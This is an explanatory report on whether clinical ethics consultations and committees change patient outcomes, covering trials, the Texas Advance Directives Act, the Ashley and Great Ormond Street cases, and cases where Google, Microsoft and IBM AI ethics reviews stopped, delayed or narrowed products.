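Extra deaths in the ethics group can explain less than half of the reduction in average intensive care stay among patients who died in the 2003 trial. In that trial, 63 per cent of the ethics group died, against 58 per cent of the usual-care group. Suppose that all the extra deaths were patients who would have survived with usual care and, unrealistically, that each of them died on arrival. The average stay among those who died would then have fallen from 7.9 days to about 7.2. The trial's figure was 6.4, so extra deaths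 alone can account for at most 0.6 of the 1.4 days. Changes in who died could explain the rest only if consultation also saved some patients who would otherwise have died after a long stay. It seems more likely that the rest is partly chance and partly doctors stopping treatment sooner for patients who were going to die anyway. In the 2000 trial, 21 patients died in each group, so there were no extra deaths to distort the average, though the patients who died in one group may still have differed from those in the other.

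The objection therefore weakens the American results but does not refute them. Researchers could largely avoid it by reporting every patient's length of stay, as Chen and colleagues did, and how many patients had died after several months.

### What newer studies add

The largest recent study comes from Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in southern Taiwan, which since 2013 has required an ethics consultation whenever a patient, relative or clinician asks to withdraw life support. In *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 1,150 patients in such cases from 2013 to 2020, including 437 with neurological conditions. Among the neurological patients, the average hospital stay fell from 30 days in the first two years to 23 in the last three, and time on a ventilator fell from 22 days to 15. The share of cases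 with a conflict between family and staff fell from 59 to 40 per cent among the neurological patients and from 45 to 31 per cent among the others.

Lin and colleagues credit the policy with these improvements, but they concede that establishing a causal link would take a control group, which their study lacks. Every patient had a consultation, and the study includes nobody from before 2013, so it compares later consultations with earlier ones. Taiwan also amended its law on withdrawing life support in 2013, and the improvements may reflect doctors getting used to the new rules. The number of consultations rose every year, so the later years may include more clear-cut cases. The consultation team, which presumably hoped to see fewer conflicts, itself recorded whether there had been one.

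The study shows that a 1,300-bed hospital can keep a mandatory trigger for ethics consultations in place for eight years. But in the last three years, neurological patients still waited an average of 12 days between entering intensive care and seeing the ethics team. They waited that long because the rule applies only once someone has proposed withdrawing treatment, and by then the most important question may be partly settled.

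The time from consultation to withdrawal of life support roughly halved for neurological patients, from 5.0 days to 2.6, but it is unclear whether this was an improvement. A quarter of these patients did not die in hospital after doctors withdrew life support, which suggests that their prognosis is hard to judge. The team's leader could also act as one of the two specialists who, under Taiwanese law, must assess whether a patient is terminally ill, so in some cases the ethics team did more than advise. This makes the study a poor guide to the effects of ordinary consultation.

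Other recent research has mostly tested alternatives to consultation. A 2024 trial coached doctors to make ethical decisions as a team, and its main measure was whether they wrote orders against intubation or resuscitation for patients who might be receiving too much treatment. According to *Conflict in intensive care units*, an August 2026 review, the coaching improved these decisions but not the ethical climate among staff. Another registry entry, Veeva's *The effect of proactive clinical ethics consultations on end of life care*, describes a planned randomised trial of consultation itself, in which ethicists would approach some critically ill patients without waiting for a request. But when Wang and colleagues searched the literature in March 2025, the most recent ethics consultation trial they included was the one from San Francisco.

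### Is a shorter stay a good outcome?

A shorter stay would show that ethicists have influence, but not that patients benefit from it. Patients may benefit when an ethicist helps to settle a conflict sooner. For example, if a family and a medical team disagree about whether to continue treatment and nobody wants to force the issue, the patient might spend another ten days on a ventilator before dying. If an ethicist helps them agree to stop on day two, the patient avoids eight days of treatment that probably nobody would have chosen. The American researchers call this "nonbeneficial treatment", meaning life support for patients who did not survive to leave the hospital. In the 2003 trial, 87 per cent of the relatives Schneiderman's team interviewed found the consultation helpful, and Nanavaty reports that relatives did not feel coerced.

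This definition depends on hindsight. If two patients with the same pneumonia and the same even chance of survival go onto ventilators and one dies, only that patient's treatment counts as nonbeneficial, although both had the same reason to try it. The Cochrane reviewers also note that some patients who died had probably wanted the treatment they received. Someone may reasonably want ten more days for a small chance of recovery, or to give a son time to fly home.

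Critics also worry that the measure serves the hospital's budget, and some bioethicists have warned against using consultation to contain costs. The evidence on savings is thin and inconsistent. Among patients who died in the 2003 trial, treatment cost an average of about $24,900 with a consultation and $30,200 without. The cost per day hardly differed, so the saving came from fewer days. In San Francisco, costs were slightly higher in the ethics group ($167,350 against $164,670), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

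Cochrane's pooled analysis of these two results shows no effect on costs, but that figure is unreliable too. For the 2003 trial, it uses a margin of error several times larger than the saving, which is hard to reconcile with the trial's own finding that the saving was unlikely to be chance (P = 0.021). In any case, shortening a stay by a day or two saves less than the average daily cost suggests, because the hospital still pays for the building and most of the staff. Bibas and colleagues also expect shorter stays to save less than people assume.

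None of this shows that ethicists push families towards cheaper decisions, and saving money does not make a decision wrong. But the satisfaction data give some reason for concern. In the 2003 trial, about 70 per cent of relatives agreed with the group's decision, compared with 81 per cent of staff, and 29 per cent of relatives found the process stressful. The trial put these questions only to people who had taken part in a consultation, so the answers cannot show whether relatives would have been happier without one.

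The San Francisco trial did compare satisfaction between the two groups. In the ethics group, 86 per cent of staff rated the patient's care highly, against 81 per cent in the other group. Among patients and relatives, the figure was lower in the ethics group, at 75 per cent against 84 per cent. Both differences could be due to chance, but they fit the Cochrane reviewers' suggestion that a service provided by the hospital may lean towards satisfying its staff.

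None of the four trials checked whether patients got the treatment they wanted, which would be the best way to settle the argument. The Cochrane reviewers counted 41 outcome measures across the trials, and none measured how far patients or their representatives took part in the decision. The reviewers suggest comparing the care patients received at the end of life with their recorded wishes. This would work only for some patients. In Kaohsiung, 4 per cent had an advance directive and about 22 per cent had expressed any wishes about the end of life. For the rest, researchers would have to rely on what relatives believed the patient wanted, which is often what the conflict was about.

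## What happens when a hospital ethics committee has the power to decide?

If a family and a doctor in Texas still disagree after an ethics consultation, the hospital's ethics committee can settle the dispute. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital may withdraw life support over the family's objection. The committee has the power to decide, as the Seattle dialysis committee did, and state law sets out how it must use that power. The power clearly strengthens the hospital's position. It is much less certain that it makes the committee a real check on doctors, partly because Texas does not require hospitals to report how often their committees disagree with doctors.

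### The Texas procedure, step by step

The procedure dates from 1999 and is part of the Texas Advance Directives Act, whose current text is in the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*. The procedure covers only patients who cannot make or communicate their own decisions. In a hypothetical case, a man is unconscious after a cardiac arrest and depends on a ventilator. His doctor considers further life support medically inappropriate and refuses to continue it, but his wife wants it continued.

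The hospital's ethics or medical committee then reviews the refusal, and the man stays on the ventilator during the review. A doctor who doesn't go through the committee has to keep treating him until his wife has had a reasonable chance to move him elsewhere, and doesn't get the legal protection the procedure provides.

On 1 June the hospital gives the wife written notice of a meeting on 8 June. It must give at least seven days' notice unless both sides agree to meet sooner. The notice explains the process, her rights and the questions the committee has to consider. She can also have her husband's records and test results from this hospital stay.

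She can bring his parents, his adult children and up to four other people to the meeting, including a lawyer or another doctor. She can explain why she wants treatment to continue and respond to the doctors. The committee then deliberates in a closed session, without the family or the staff treating him.

The committee is not allowed to judge the man's quality of life. It has to consider whether the treatment would prolong dying or hasten death, cause serious pain that its benefits do not outweigh, make another life-threatening problem seriously worse, fall outside the prevailing standard of care, or go against his documented wishes. The question about prolonging dying is very broad, because a ventilator prolongs the dying of anyone who will die soon anyway. A committee that accepts the doctor's prognosis will therefore rarely have trouble finding a reason to agree with the doctor.

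If the committee agrees with the doctor, it must explain its reasons in writing, and the hospital must keep the man on the ventilator for another 25 days while staff look for a doctor or hospital willing to take him. If it disagrees, the 25-day period does not start. He or his family pays for any transfer. If another hospital would be more likely to accept him with a tracheostomy or a feeding tube, his doctors must perform the operation, as long as it is medically acceptable and his wife consents. The 25 days then begin only after the operation.

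In the simplest case, the patient's wife receives the decision on 8 June, and the hospital's duty to provide life support ends after 3 July. Comfort care continues, and so do artificial food and fluids unless they would harm him, fail to prolong his life or go against his or his wife's documented wishes. His wife can ask a court for more time, but the judge may grant it only after concluding that it is reasonable to expect to find someone willing to treat him. The Act does not require the judge to decide whether the committee was right.

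Doctors and hospitals that have followed these steps are immune from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline, even if the prognosis was wrong. The Quinlan ruling offered similar immunity to doctors carrying out a family's wish to stop treatment, while a Texas committee can give it to doctors who stop treatment against the family's wishes.

The legislature lengthened the timetable in 2023. The table draws on the Texas Hospital Association's *House Bill 3162* (2023), a guide for member hospitals.

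| | Before September 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the meeting | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Continued treatment after the decision | 10 days | 25 days |
| Shortest total, if the family does not waive notice | 12 days | 32 days |
| Operation to make a transfer easier | No such duty | Required under certain conditions |
| Report to the state | None | Within 180 days of the notice |

The same law barred committees from considering a disability the patient had before admission, unless it was relevant to whether the treatment was medically appropriate.

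Texas is one of many states that let doctors refuse to provide life support. *US State Statutes Addressing Unilateral Clinician Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment*, a 2025 survey, found that 49 of 51 statutes explicitly supported clinicians who decline to start or continue at least one form of it. Thirty-two accepted medical reasons, 34 accepted reasons of conscience, and many accepted both. Only 18 of the 32 that accepted medical reasons required the clinician to tell the patient or family. Texas sets a date on which the refusing doctor's duty to treat ends, but it also requires a hearing that many doctors elsewhere don't need.

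### Why the Texas figures say so little

Under the 2023 law, hospitals now have to tell the state when they start the process, whether the committee met, and whether the patient moved elsewhere, died on life support or had it withdrawn after the 25 days. The state publishes the totals, but hospitals don't have to report what the committee decided. If a patient goes home before the deadline, the report could look the same whether the committee sided with the family or the doctor. Readers therefore can't use these reports to work out the share of refusals that a committee rejects, which is the most useful figure for judging its independence.

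Few cases have been reported so far. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) states that no hospital filed a report between September 2023, when reporting became mandatory, and the end of that year. That figure is almost meaningless, because even a hospital that began the process on the first day had until the end of February to file. According to *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), a post on a blog about medical futility disputes, later and more informative reports show that almost no hospitals use the process, although the disputes are surely as common as ever.

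The post offers four explanations, with very different implications for the committee's influence. Hospitals may be settling conflicts through better communication, mediation and time-limited trials of treatment, which the post says resolve 95 per cent of conflicts. Families may be giving in because they know the hospital will win. Doctors may be giving in because the process is cumbersome and brings bad publicity. Or hospitals may simply not be reporting.

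If families are giving in, the committee has great power even when it never meets. If doctors are giving in, the longer timetable may have given them a reason to continue treatment, even though the process was meant to let them end it. Better mediation would be good news, but it wouldn't show that the power to decide had helped, because hospitals without that power mediate too. The near-absence of reports doesn't show which explanation is right, but comparing how similar disputes end in Texas and in a state without a deadline would help.

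### Deciding about resuscitation

Hospitals can also give their ethics committees a narrower power through internal policy. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, a policy allowed the ethics committee to support withholding resuscitation against a family's wishes. A hospital policy cannot grant immunity from a lawsuit, so this support probably protects a doctor less than a Texas committee's does.

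Resuscitation is a special case because staff attempt it unless someone has ordered them not to. In *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2019), Georgiou and Georgiou argue that American doctors' judgment about resuscitation gets no deference, even in the last days of a terminal illness. They add that either state statutes forbid doctors from unilaterally ordering staff not to resuscitate, or hospital policies do not enforce such orders. These claims are too sweeping, as the Massachusetts policy shows, but the default does put doctors who think resuscitation would be harmful in a difficult position.

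Some clinicians respond with a "slow code", a deliberately delayed or half-hearted resuscitation attempt. In *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies*, McLennan, Bak and Knochel (2025) blame the default rules for this practice. Their argument supports one of the better points in favor of giving committees the power to decide. A family that faces a committee at least knows that the hospital has refused, while a family whose relative gets a slow code may believe that the staff did everything they could.

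### The Ashley case

A committee's approval can also have more influence than the conditions attached to it. In 2004 the parents of Ashley, a six-year-old girl in Seattle with a severe developmental disability, asked doctors to limit her growth with high doses of hormones and prevent her sexual development by surgically removing her uterus and breast buds. They argued that she would be more comfortable, and easier to move and include in family life. Children's Hospital had no policy for this new kind of request, so the parents and doctors took it to the ethics committee.

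*Investigative Report Regarding the "Ashley Treatment"* (Carlson and Dorfman, 2007), written for the state's disability watchdog, uses the committee's minutes, letters and interviews with two of the doctors to reconstruct what followed. The committee heard the parents and physicians, deliberated in private and agreed that the likely benefits to Ashley outweighed the risks. It also recognised that it could not settle whether the sterilisation was legal, and advised the parents to hire a lawyer and obtain a "court review".

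The parents hired a lawyer, who wrote to Ashley's father that they did not need a court order because sterilisation was not the sole purpose of the treatment. The father gave the letter to the doctors. The surgeon, who also had the committee's written recommendation, believed the letter was the court review. He checked with the hospital's medical director, got approval and operated.

Washington's Supreme Court had ruled in 1980 that parents cannot consent to such a sterilisation on their own. A judge has to approve it after a hearing in which a disinterested person represents the child, and there is a heavy presumption against approval. In that case, the court found that many of the required points could not be proved because the girl, at sixteen, was too young, and Ashley was ten years younger. Carlson and Dorfman concluded that the hysterectomy had broken state law, and the hospital publicly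 agreed, as HeraldNet's *Hospital admits girl's hysterectomy wrong* reported. They also gave a legal opinion that the hormones and breast surgery should have gone to court, a question no Washington court had decided.

The committee's endorsement has no label on the outcome scale because it agreed with the plan. Its advice to go to court was in effect "overruled", though apparently through a misunderstanding rather than defiance. The evidence is unusually strong because it includes minutes written at the time and an admission against the hospital's interest. The committee had only advisory authority, and the hospital's procedures did not stop the surgery when the court order was missing. A formal veto might have helped, but only if someone had checked for the court order before the operation.

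The hospital's remedies addressed this gap. It agreed to forbid sterilisations of people with developmental disabilities without a court order, except in emergencies, and to build checks into its computer systems that would stop staff from scheduling one. It agreed to similar rules for treatments that limit growth, with pharmacy checks on high hormone doses where feasible. It also promised to appoint an advocate for people with developmental disabilities to the committee. An advocate would have been well placed to argue a side that neither the parents nor the doctors had a reason to argue, though this might not have changed the committee's mind.

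### A judge's view from England

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London held a similar discussion in 2020 without even the parents present. The patient, X, was a nine-year-old girl with brain damage, chronic lung disease and a failing kidney transplant. Her doctors thought she was dying and wanted to limit further treatment. The ethics committee agreed that more invasive treatment was not in her interests. Wilkinson and Dunn report in *Must Clinical Ethics Committees Involve Patients or Families in their Meetings?* that the committee had heard evidence from the medical professionals. Nobody had asked for the parents' views, and staff told them the outcome later that day.

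When the dispute reached the High Court, the judge, Russell (2020), wrote in *Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children NHS Foundation Trust v MX* that deciding without any prior consultation or participation "cannot be good practice and should generally be unacceptable". The court heard that no definitive guidance existed on how ethics committees should involve families. The hospital later apologised and explained that it had called the meeting urgently.

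The omission affected the discussion itself as well as the parents' feelings. X could not speak or see, and the committee was weighing what further treatment would give her. It did so without the details her father gave the court: she loved music, had once known fifteen letters of sign language, and liked to swipe a nurse's badge off her bed and laugh at the scolding.

Still, much of its conclusion stood. After two mediation meetings and reports from independent experts, the parents stopped opposing most of the limits, including those on invasive ventilation and on mechanical replacement of her kidney function. Two limits the hospital wanted remained in dispute: a ban on Optiflow, a gentle form of breathing support through the nose, and a ban on any return to intensive care. Russell allowed Optiflow for short periods if the senior doctor at the bedside thought it would help, and declined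 to rule out intensive care. The judge and the outside experts, rather than the ethics committee, "narrowed" the hospital's plan.

An English judge decides directly what is in the child's best interests and is not bound by a committee's opinion. A badly run committee is therefore less dangerous in England than in Texas, where the judge considers only the prospects of a transfer.

### Can a hospital judge its own dispute?

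The Texas procedure keeps the attending physician off the committee but does not require any members from outside the hospital. The people who decide may work with that physician every week, and their employer may be losing money on the patient. In a filing in *Kelly v. Houston Methodist* (2019), the person who coordinated the review for a patient named Chris Dunn also described being personally involved in communications between his family and his clinicians. The committee found his life support inappropriate. A family already in conflict with the hospital could hardly be expected to see this process as neutral, though none of this shows that the committee was biased.

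Defenders can answer, with some force, that the search for a transfer provides an outside check, because another hospital can take the patient if its doctors think the treatment worthwhile. But a hospital may also refuse because it has no bed or because the patient's insurance pays badly. Since 2023 the written decision has had to list the hospitals that staff contacted before the meeting and any reasons those hospitals gave, which should help families understand why a transfer was refused.

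Ontario sends such disputes to an independent tribunal, the Consent and Capacity Board. *Ethical failings of CPSO policy and the health care consent act* objects that the province's rules give doctors too little discretion, since a 2015 policy required them to provide requested life support unless they had consent to withhold it. This objection concerns the standard the province applies and doesn't count against having an independent decision-maker. A legislature could give a tribunal a standard more favourable to doctors and still remove the conflict of interest.

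Critics also say that families get too little protection for a decision about someone's life. In July 2020 a Texas appeals court called the Act "likely unconstitutional", according to *UK High Court Criticizes Hospital's Lack of Procedural Due Process* (2020). The Act remained law, and the 2023 changes met part of the criticism by giving families more time and a clear right to bring a lawyer. Families still cannot hear the deliberations or learn the committee members' full surnames, and the patient has no independent advocate. Washington's courts have required more protection in sterilisation cases. When a girl's court-appointed guardian simply agreed with her parents and waived many of her rights, the appeals court called the appointment a "meaningless gesture".

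More procedure also has drawbacks. If a patient is in pain and the doctors are right, the move from 12 days to 32 means nearly three more weeks of treatment that does him no good. Part-time committees may also struggle to meet higher standards. After the Great Ormond Street ruling, Sokol (2020) wondered in *A wake-up call for clinical ethics committees* whether some would collapse under the new expectations and whether doctors would refer fewer cases. These drawbacks are a good argument against turning every ethics discussion into a trial, but a much weaker one against more procedure when the committee can end a patient's life support, because the family has no later chance to put its case.

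The power may also affect some groups of patients more than others. People with disabilities have particular reason to worry, because a committee that thinks it is judging a treatment may really be judging the value of the life it would prolong. The 2023 limit addresses this, but it makes an exception for relevant disabilities, and the committee decides what is relevant. Texas also collects each patient's race, sex, age group and insurance status, but so few cases are reported that only a very large difference between groups could be distinguished from chance.

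The risk would remain if individual doctors made these decisions. *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions*, a 2025 interview study at three hospital systems, found that no clinician interviewed thought hospital policy addressed disparities in withholding or withdrawing life support. Participants at all three systems said that some clinicians would refuse treatment that could not work physiologically, but only those at one system reported that a second physician had to agree. A committee at least has to put its reasons in the patient's record, where a lawyer or researcher can later look for a pattern.

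## When did company ethics reviews stop a sale or change a launch?

Some company reviewers can refuse a plan outright, a power most hospital ethicists lack. Reviewers at Google, Microsoft and IBM, or the executives above them, are known to have turned down a handful of sales and held back several products, nearly all between 2018 and 2022. A company panel can keep its decision and reasons private, whereas a Texas hospital committee has to give the family its reasons in writing. Several of the known cases come from one Reuters article, *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), for which the heads of AI ethics at the three companies described their panels' vetoes. They chose which cases to describe, and the article quotes no rejected customer or disappointed salesperson.

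### From submission to verdict

As the first step in its process, Microsoft requires staff to notify its Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use", according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure hosted by the OECD. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) applies the term to systems whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. For example, a sales team that wants to build a patient-ranking system for a hospital must report the plan because the system would influence who gets care.

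Reviewers then work with the team to identify risks, test for them and agree on safeguards. In 2021 the panel included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, and it took at least one difficult case to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Smith also co-leads the Responsible AI Council, whose senior executives from engineering, sales and other parts of the business oversee the whole programme. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which worked with product designers, was separate from the panel.

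Google's AI Principles reviews, which began in 2018, relied more on employees to request them. Any team could ask for one, according to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, and Google encouraged employees at every level to apply. The reviewers also looked through a pipeline of research papers and product ideas. By 2023 they were reviewing every generative AI project, whether or not a team had requested a review.

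Google's reviewers worked out which of the company's principles applied, weighed the likely benefits and harms, and looked for precedents among earlier cases. Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* lists three possible verdicts: approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Common conditions included testing the product with people from varied backgrounds and publishing a model card, a short document that describes what a model can and cannot do. If a decision might affect several products, it went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, who made the final decision.

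Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other companies, had two committees of its own, nicknamed Lemonaid and Iced Tea. Lemonaid reviewed potential deals and had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers.

Neither company's description of its process includes a formal appeal. A team that disliked a decision could presumably take its case to senior executives, but the people the product would affect could not. The patients in the hospital example would not even know about the review.

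Google has since changed this system. OODA Loop reported that the company restructured its small central review team after the team lost its leader. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes executives with expertise in responsible AI making the launch decisions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that approves new models, and other forums and central risk reviewers that examine the applications built on them. Google still has people who can stop a launch, but it is harder to tell how much of their work is ethics review.

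### How many reviews end in a refusal?

Microsoft's reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive uses since 2019, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. They handled almost nine cases a week in that last year, while the median American hospital ethics service handles three a year. Over 30 per cent of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence. Nearly 30 per cent involved custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those systems were in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a more routine review.

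The company does not give the number of refusals alongside these totals. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft claimed to have declined to build some applications. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the work as "hands-on counseling", which suggests that most teams receive advice or conditions.

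Two cases in the 2026 report fit that description. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a sensitive use review before its release in March 2026. The agent asks for approval before sending or changing anything that the user has not already authorised, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, asks follow-up questions when a user leaves out important details, and Microsoft first released it only to some American adults. Microsoft doesn't reveal what the product teams had planned before the review. They may have intended to include these safeguards anyway, so neither case can go on the outcome scale.

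Google's figures are less complete. Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months and said that most of the projects complied with its principles. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) puts that year's total in the hundreds and reports that most products could launch if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. The *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives the most recent known count, more than 500, and describes it as more than double the previous year's.

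That implies roughly 250 reviews in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 post's claim of "thousands" since 2019. Either Google did many more reviews in the earlier years or it was counting different things. Without a breakdown of verdicts, the totals don't show how often a review stopped a sale or changed a launch.

### The lender that Google Cloud turned away

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google's staff expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and they wanted to enter it. Google Cloud's Lemonaid committee discussed the idea for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee, told Reuters that members worried a system trained on past lending data could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised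 groups.

The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until researchers found better ways to combat the bias. "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions," it wrote in a policy for staff. It also told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to build credit products someday.

This case counts as "changed", and the evidence is better than for most company cases because Reuters quotes both the policy and an insider. It is unclear whether the policy still stands. In 2023 Google listed finance among the areas that deserved particular attention in reviews. That could mean Google had begun to consider such projects one by one, or that reviewers were still enforcing the ban.

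### Face recognition

Microsoft's best-known refusal became public in April 2019, when Smith described it at a Stanford University conference. A California law enforcement agency had wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan everyone they stopped. Smith said the system would have led officers to hold too many women and minorities for questioning, because its developers had trained it mostly on pictures of white men. Microsoft did agree to supply face recognition to an American prison, because it considered the setting limited enough.

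The refusal counts as "changed", but Smith was speaking for the company, and we can't tell from his account how much the reviewers contributed. In June 2020 Microsoft extended the refusal to all US police departments until Congress passed a national law on the technology. Microsoft is not known to have reversed it. The refusal came before California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras, which began in 2020 and then lapsed.

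Google had made a broader decision in December 2018, when Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, announced that it would "hold off" on selling a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* attributed this to the new review process. Google later offered approved media companies a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities in videos. In 2025, its developer documentation still ruled out identifying specific individuals with its main image-analysis service. Walker described a delay, but it has lasted so many years that "changed" is the better label.

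Early in the Covid pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired IBM's ethics board of about 20 department leaders, told Reuters that the board declined because staff could check people manually, which would intrude less on privacy and leave no photos in a database. The refusal also counts as "changed", though the evidence is one insider's account.

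Reuters also reports that IBM announced the end of its face recognition service six months later. The interval was probably shorter, since IBM's chief executive told Congress in June 2020 that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. In 2023 IBM nevertheless took on a contract worth about £55 million for a British Home Office biometrics platform that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM argued that this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and could not search live video for faces. That reading of "general-purpose" is defensible, but many people who welcomed the 2020 announcement would not have expected it to allow such a contract.

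### Reading emotions from faces

Google's top council decided in 2020 to hold back new services that infer emotions. Jen Gennai, who founded Google's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that one reason was that people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. But the company already sold a service, released in 2015, that sorted photos of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The Iced Tea committee put this service under review in 2021, and Google's developer documentation still listed the same four categories in 2025. Google's reviewers apparently found it easier to block new products than to withdraw one that customers were using.

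In June 2022 Microsoft closed the emotion-reading feature of its face analysis service to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It also retired features that guessed a person's age and gender. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether inferences about them hold across different groups of people. Microsoft kept the technology for an app that describes the world to blind people.

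That withdrawal is one of the clearest examples of a change, because customers could see the feature disappear. Who caused it is less clear. Microsoft presented it as part of bringing the service into line with its new internal rules on responsible AI. Crampton's office had written those rules, so the ethics staff probably deserve much of the credit. Microsoft is not known to have reversed the decision, and since February 2025 European law has banned emotion inference in most workplaces and schools.

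### Synthetic voices and images

Microsoft's reviewers spent more than two years debating software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It could restore the voices of people with speech impairments, but it could also be used to fake recordings of politicians. The panel consulted Smith and eventually approved a full release in February 2021, on the condition that Microsoft verify each speaker's consent and that a trained team approve each purchase. Because of these limits, which Crampton described to Reuters, the case counts as "narrowed", though the release was also long delayed.

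Microsoft kept the consent requirement when it later introduced a version that needed only about a minute of speech. But the rules have probably become less effective at preventing deepfakes, because anyone Microsoft turns away can now find voice-cloning software elsewhere.

Google loosened one such limit on its image generator, Imagen. In 2022, reviewers recognised that a tool that could draw people might produce deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, and Google blocked it from generating people at all, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, particularly because competitors' tools had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could detect the photorealistic ones. Google began allowing images of people as long as their faces did not look real.

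Google decided not to release Imagen to the public in 2022, citing the model's tendency to produce lighter-skinned people and Western gender stereotypes. A year later, after rivals' image generators had become popular, Google reported a compromise on photorealistic images of people. It would make the technology available with strict testing and safety filters. The case counts as "delayed" and then "narrowed". Google chose the example itself, but its account is more credible because it includes some unflattering details.

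### The pledge that Google dropped

Google's reviewers also had a list of things the company had promised never to do. Google adopted the list in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the 2023 report still included all four promises. Google would not design or deploy technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons or other technologies mainly meant to injure people, surveillance tools that broke internationally accepted norms, or technologies whose purpose violated international law and human rights.

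In February 2025 Google replaced its principles and removed the list of promises. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new version, does not mention the deleted promises. The new principles still include a commitment to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weighing benefits against risks, which preserves parts of the first and last promises but not the specific ones on weapons and surveillance. Google said it made the change because AI had become a general-purpose technology, countries were competing to lead in it, and democracies and companies should work together to support national security.

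In 2023, a reviewer could refuse a proposal for a weapons system by pointing to a published promise, but since February 2025 the reviewer would have to argue that the risks outweighed the benefits, and an executive could reasonably disagree. The change counts as "later reversed", and the evidence is very strong because both versions are public. Protesters deserve at least as much credit for the original success as any ethicist does.

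Google then expanded its military work. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified tasks, according to a Kyodo report relayed in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). The agreement reportedly excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Google's old promises were broader, since they also protected foreigners from abusive surveillance and covered human-controlled weapons. Google could argue that the old wording might have permitted the deal too, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to hurt anyone. In May the Pentagon announced such agreements with eight companies, including Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

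Some employees objected. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner writes that he fought the deal from inside the company and complains that nobody evaluated the framework he had proposed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts, Biddle (2026) reported in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Neither had the authority to decide on the contract, and it is not publicly known whether anyone who reviewed it for Google raised similar objections.

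| Decision | Outcome | Strength of evidence | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google holds back general face recognition, 2018 | Changed | Moderate: public statement, and the product never appeared | No reversal known |
| Microsoft refuses Californian police, made public in 2019 | Changed | Weak to moderate: company's account | Wider police ban since 2020; no reversal known |
| IBM refuses fever-detecting cameras, 2020 | Changed | Weak to moderate: one insider | Refusal not known to have been reversed; IBM later took on other face-matching work |
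| Google Cloud refuses credit scoring, 2020 | Changed | Moderate to good: insider and written policy | Unclear |
| Google holds back new emotion-reading services, 2020 | Changed | Weak to moderate: one insider | Unclear; the older service was still available in 2025 |
| Microsoft limits synthetic voices, 2021 | Delayed, then narrowed | Moderate: insider, and customers can see the limits | No reversal known |
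| Microsoft withdraws emotion reading, 2022 | Changed | Strong on the result, weaker on the cause | No reversal known |
| Google withholds Imagen, 2022 | Delayed, then narrowed | Moderate: company's account with unflattering details | Released with safeguards |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 | Later reversed | Strong: both versions are public | Dropped in February 2025 |

### Reviewers, law, protest or money?

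Reviewers deserve the most credit when they refuse a lucrative, legal project that the public doesn't know about. The credit-scoring case comes closest. Google's staff saw a large market, and there were no protests because the public hadn't heard of the deal, but the committee's own members voted it down. Legal risk may have contributed a little, because American lenders were forbidden to discriminate by race or sex and a biased system could have exposed both companies to lawsuits. But other companies sold AI credit scoring under the same laws, so the reviewers are the best explanation for the refusal. The decision cost Google relatively little, though, because it gave up one customer and a possible future business but no existing revenue.

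The two years of debate over synthetic voices also suggest that the reviewers influenced the outcome. No law at the time required the consent checks, and Microsoft could have earned money sooner by releasing the software without them. But the reviewers were changing a product that Microsoft could still sell, which is easier than stopping one.

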